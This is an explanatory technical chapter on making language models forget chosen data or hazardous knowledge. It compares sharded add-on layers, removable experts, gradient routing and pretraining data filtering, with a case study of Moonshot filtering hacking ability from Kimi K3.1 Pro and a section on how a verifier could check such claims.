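To remove hazardous knowledge after training, a provider has to find it in weights that all of the training data shaped. SISA avoids this search for ordinary deletion requests by letting each example affect only one constituent model. Language model developers have adapted the idea by confining chosen data to small add-on layers, separate subnetworks or marked weights. They also filter out chosen material before training starts.

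### Sharding a language model

A provider could split its text into 20 shards, pretrain a language model on each, and average the models' probabilities for every next token. The main drawback would be that each model trains on much less data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens into 20 shards would leave each model with 27.5 billion, or about four per weight instead of 80.

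A common rule for using computation efficiently is to train on roughly 20 tokens per weight, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) followed for a small model in *Beyond Data Filtering*. By that rule, 27.5 billion tokens suit a model with about 1.4 billion weights. The provider would have to train either 20 large models poorly or 20 small ones.

Sharding would not increase total training computation, since each token would still go through only one model. But as in any SISA system, every answer would require running all 20 models. With 6.9 billion weights each, the models would take up 276 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, compared with about 14 for a single model.

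Most adaptations therefore use one shared base model and isolate only the data that someone is likely to want removed.

### Add-on layers for fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning is the easiest stage to shard, because the dataset is small and the provider often knows who supplied each record. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, propose a method called S³T, which trains different add-on layers on different slices of the data. It uses LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix $\overline W$ of the original model and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

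$$W=\overline W+X^\top Y$$

If $\overline W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, and $X$ and $Y$ have 16 rows each, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Setting $X$ or $Y$ to zero restores the original layer.

The provider divides the data into shards and slices, as in SISA. For each shard, it trains the add-on for the model's last layer on slice 1, with all other add-ons switched off. It then freezes that add-on, trains the one for the layer below on slices 1 and 2, and continues down the network. If someone deletes a record in slice 3, the provider switches off the third add-on and every later one. The first two were not trained on slice 3, so the model can keep running without retraining.

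A deletion from slice 1 would disable every add-on in that copy, so the provider trains several copies with the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders could be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the fourth copy still has working add-ons for slices 2, 3 and 4. If a deletion from slice 2 follows, the provider switches to the third copy, where the add-ons for slices 3 and 4 still work.

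The benefit is easy to estimate for five shards with four slices each, if requests fall evenly and the provider retrains only when nothing usable is left. With SISA, that happens once deletions have hit slice 1 in all five shards. The expected number of requests is

$$20\Big(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\tfrac15\Big)\approx 46$$

With S³T and four orders, deletions have to affect all 20 slices, which takes about 72 requests on average. In an experiment with image classifiers, SISA ran out of working models after about 40 requests. S³T lasted longer, but it requires training each shard's add-ons four times before the first request arrives.

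Removal is exact for the fine-tuning data because the add-ons that stay on have the same distribution as if the deleted record had never existed. However, the result is equivalent to training on the surviving slices only. Full retraining would also use the other records in slice 3 and all the later slices, which S³T no longer uses.

The method doesn't cover the base model. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that nobody asks to delete pretraining data, which limits how useful the method is for removing hazardous knowledge.

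Training one slice at a time barely affected accuracy. Meta's Llama 2 13B scored 51.6% on MMLU after S³T's slice-by-slice training and 51.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it had scored 50.5% before either kind of training, so this test provides little evidence of how well the add-ons can hold new knowledge.

### Experts that a provider can drop

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, separate much larger datasets. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several alternative subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The output for an input $x$ is

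$$y=\sum_{i\in T(x)}p_i(x)\,M_i(x)$$

where $T(x)$ is the set of chosen experts, $M_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $p_i(x)$ is the weight that the router gives it.

Developers normally train all the experts and the router together, so any document can affect every part. Shi and colleagues instead start with a public model of 7 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of public text. Each owner of a closed dataset takes a copy, freezes it, and trains one new expert alongside the public one. Because every new expert learns to work with the same public expert, the new experts also work reasonably well with each other. The router has a separate row of numbers for each expert, and the owner trains the new expert's row on the same closed data. To drop a dataset, the provider deletes its expert and its row.

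This removal is exact for an entire closed dataset, with one exception. Shi and colleagues describe an optional last step in which each owner picks public documents that resemble its closed data, and the developers use them to tune all the router's rows together. Because the closed data influences this choice, a slight trace of it remains in the other rows after its expert is removed. A provider that wants strictly exact removal can skip this step with little loss in performance. With seven closed datasets, the step raised the average score on 31 tasks only from 51.3 to 52.4.

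Removing a single document takes more work. If the document is in a closed dataset, the provider has to retrain the expert trained on that dataset, which originally took 50 billion tokens. If it is in the public data, the provider has to retrain the public model and then every expert built on it. Training the public model took three days on 512 high-end graphics processors.

The best alternative to FlexOlmo that Shi and colleagues tried resembles SISA's averaging. It combines the output probabilities of separate models, each trained starting from the public model, and scored 47.6 on the same tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. FlexOlmo was therefore clearly better than combining whole models. In a smaller test with three closed datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together averaged 46.3 with the same training computation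 and 51.5 with twice as much.

When the researchers dropped the expert for news, the model became worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks. They had used a classifier to separate news from the rest of the web text, so any article it missed would have stayed in the public data. Dropping the expert removes a particular collection of news articles exactly, but not everything the model knows about the news.

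### Steering knowledge into removable weights

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, confines knowledge to chosen weights inside a single network. Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. To make biology removable, for example, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units. They then trained differently on three groups of documents:

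| Document | Biology weights during prediction | Weights that the training step changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly biology | on | biology weights only |
| Clearly something else | off | all other weights |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | on | both |

During training, the biology weights are switched off for some documents to prepare the rest of the network to work without those weights. After training, the biology weights are set to zero.

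The method is designed for imperfect labels. Once the biology weights have specialised, an unlabelled biology article mostly changes those weights too, although its updates aren't restricted to them. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a model of 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, then removing its knowledge of Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A smaller share leaked into the other weights in larger models, though even the largest one tested was tiny by current standards.

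Gradient routing does not remove any of the data exactly, even with perfect labels. In the biology experiment, 90% of the non-biology articles trained both groups of weights together. The biology weights therefore affected the gradients for the rest of the network, so biology articles still influenced the model indirectly after the biology weights were removed. A provider could prevent this by switching off the biology weights for every document not labelled as biology. But an unlabelled biology article would then change only the ordinary weights, and the method would no longer tolerate mislabelled data.

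The biology experiment used a model with 254 million weights and 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM made the model worse at predicting biology text than either filter did. On the related subjects, the SGTM model's accuracy at predicting text was between those of the two filtered models. SGTM also slowed general learning, which the researchers estimated was equivalent to losing 5% to 6% of the training computation.

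They then retrained each model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model did. The model that had unlearned with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, while the strictly filtered model and SGTM each needed 92 million. SGTM's small lead over the weakly filtered model may partly reflect a less capable model overall, because the lead mostly disappeared when the comparison started from a filtered model that was equally less capable.

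All these measurements concern how well a model predicts text. The models were too small for tests such as WMDP, so the experiments don't show that the method would stop a capable model from helping with a dangerous task.

Researchers have since extended the approach. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) gives a language model one large core and a small removable module for each labelled dataset. The provider can choose which modules to run, for example enabling a virology module only for approved users. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to larger models than earlier work, which had stopped at 5 billion weights. Its models have 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in ordinary fine-tuning. The method routes the updates into add-ons on a frozen pretrained model, so removing an add-on can't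 remove anything the model learned in pretraining.

### Filtering the training data

Data filtering is simpler, since a model can't learn directly from a document it never trains on. O'Brien and colleagues tested it on knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 biology papers and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. This filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. For the last 50 billion tokens of training, they also tried a milder version that used a small classifier to restore flagged documents that seemed harmless. This reduced the share of documents removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%.

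They tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, far above chance, so they dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. On this version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the filtering caused no noticeable loss on subjects outside biology.

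The researchers then trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this training better than models protected by circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that, much like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. The difference was clearest with harmless training data. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, which suggests that the filtered models had little suppressed knowledge to recover.

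O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run it could easily continue for longer. They think good training material would be harder for an attacker to get, since the WMDP questions and papers were expensive to produce. That difficulty protects the model only if the attacker can't collect the filtered documents from the web, where the developer found them.

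Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 biology questions from the summaries of scientific papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary, which is consistent with Shumailov and colleagues' argument about in-context learning. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a helpful prompt together. A provider that keeps its weights private could take advantage of the model's ability to use information in its prompt by giving trusted users access to a database of the removed documents, while everyone else uses the filtered model alone.

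Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that another project's models, which were trained without toxic text, did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, while a model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without any special knowledge.

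*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, so the model can still learn from the harmless parts of a text. It reports that this works better than document filtering at removing unwanted capabilities while keeping useful ones, and that the effect is larger in bigger models. But its classifier identifies tokens related to a dangerous subject, which are not necessarily the ones that make a model more capable of causing harm.

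### Filtering a skill

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing its weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the model became better at hacking as training continued, and traced this to security content in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

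Moonshot compared the results on its own test, in which a model has to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code and a short hint, and succeeds if it can make the program run code of its choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
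|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without it, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points over Kimi K3, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an outside test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also found the released model highly capable. It performed about as well as one of Anthropic's strongest closed models from June at attacking three simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one.

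The filtering may have had a small effect partly because Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, and filtering couldn't remove what the earlier model had already learned. The bigger reason is probably that Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general programming ability, and finding a flaw in a program requires understanding how the program works. This fits the warning from Barez and colleagues that capabilities can be built from harmless parts.

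*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot aimed to avoid publishing weights that would advance the state of the art in AI hacking. Moonshot didn't say that it had removed the model's hacking ability. A provider can meet the narrower aim with a model that scores 81%, as long as stronger closed models already exist.

### Missed documents, lost knowledge and cost

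The methods differ most in what happens to documents that the provider fails to identify:

| Method | Effect of a missed document | Useful knowledge lost | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on layers (S³T) | stays in another slice or in the base model | the rest of the slice and all later slices | training several copies of the add-ons |
| Separate experts (FlexOlmo) | stays in the public model or another expert | everything only that dataset taught | nearly three times as many active weights per token as the public model |
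| Gradient routing (SGTM) | mostly goes into the removable weights | some knowledge of related subjects | 5% to 6% of training computation |
| Data filtering | trains the model as usual | whatever the filter wrongly removes | less than 1% of training computation |

A filter has to balance missed documents against wrongly removed ones. According to Shilov and colleagues, the filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the documents it targeted, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. In a dataset with a million targeted documents, such a filter would miss 20,000 of them and remove about 1.2 million others. Shilov and colleagues also cite evidence that the number of harmful documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow. A fixed miss rate would then become more dangerous with scale, because more harmful documents would get through.

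Gradient routing tolerates such errors better, but the evidence for filtering comes from much larger models. A provider could combine the two by filtering out the documents it is sure should be excluded and routing the uncertain ones into removable weights. The filtered documents would then have no influence on the model, but the removable weights would have fewer clear examples to learn from.

For personal records, S³T and FlexOlmo have an advantage over filtering because they can respond to requests nobody foresaw. A provider that relies on filtering and discovers a missed document after training has to retrain or fall back on approximate unlearning.

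### What a verifier could check

A provider's claim that it filtered its data is about a procedure, and it can't be proved from the finished weights. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how they found it, how much there was, or how they tested the result.

A verifier would first need the original dataset, the filter and the resulting training files, all committed in advance as in the SISA audit. Rerunning the filter is practical. For *Deep Ignorance*, the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. If the rerun produces the same files, the provider applied the filter it described.

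The verifier also has to judge whether the filter was good enough. If experts read 3,000 randomly chosen documents from the filtered data and find nothing hazardous, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one document in 1,000 is hazardous. In a dataset of 300 million documents, that still allows for about 300,000 hazardous ones. Reading documents that the filter only narrowly accepted would probably reveal more mistakes than reading a random sample.

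Public scrutiny is difficult because publishing the removed documents would give attackers a ready-made collection of the material that the provider wants to keep from them. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld the removed documents. A regulator or another trusted verifier would have to inspect such a collection in private.

The verifier then needs evidence that training used the filtered files. This requires either a training log and recomputation or one of the cryptographic proofs described earlier, and those proofs are still far too slow for a full pretraining run. Forging the log would at least be harder than after a single deletion. If a filter should have removed 8.42% of the documents, an unfiltered minibatch of 1,000 documents would contain about 84 of them. The forger would have to alter nearly every step, and trying even a few substitute minibatches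 per step would take more computation than honest training. Random checks would also be much more likely to find an altered step.

Separable models make some checks simpler. With S³T and FlexOlmo, a verifier can compare the frozen weights with the published base model bit by bit to confirm that fine-tuning or training on a closed dataset didn't change them. The verifier can also see that the provider has deleted an expert or switched off an add-on. Neither check shows that the remaining experts or add-ons never trained on the same data, so the verifier still needs their training logs. With gradient routing, the verifier can confirm that the marked weights are zero, but has to test the model to measure how much knowledge leaked into the other weights.

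Gradient routing and FlexOlmo also let a verifier measure the effect of removal by testing the same model with and without the removable part. To make that comparison for a filtered model, the provider has to train a second, unfiltered version. Moonshot trained one and published its score, but Maier points out that outsiders can't check the comparison. Anyone can test the filtered model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, because its weights are public, but only Moonshot has the unfiltered version, which scored 90.5%.
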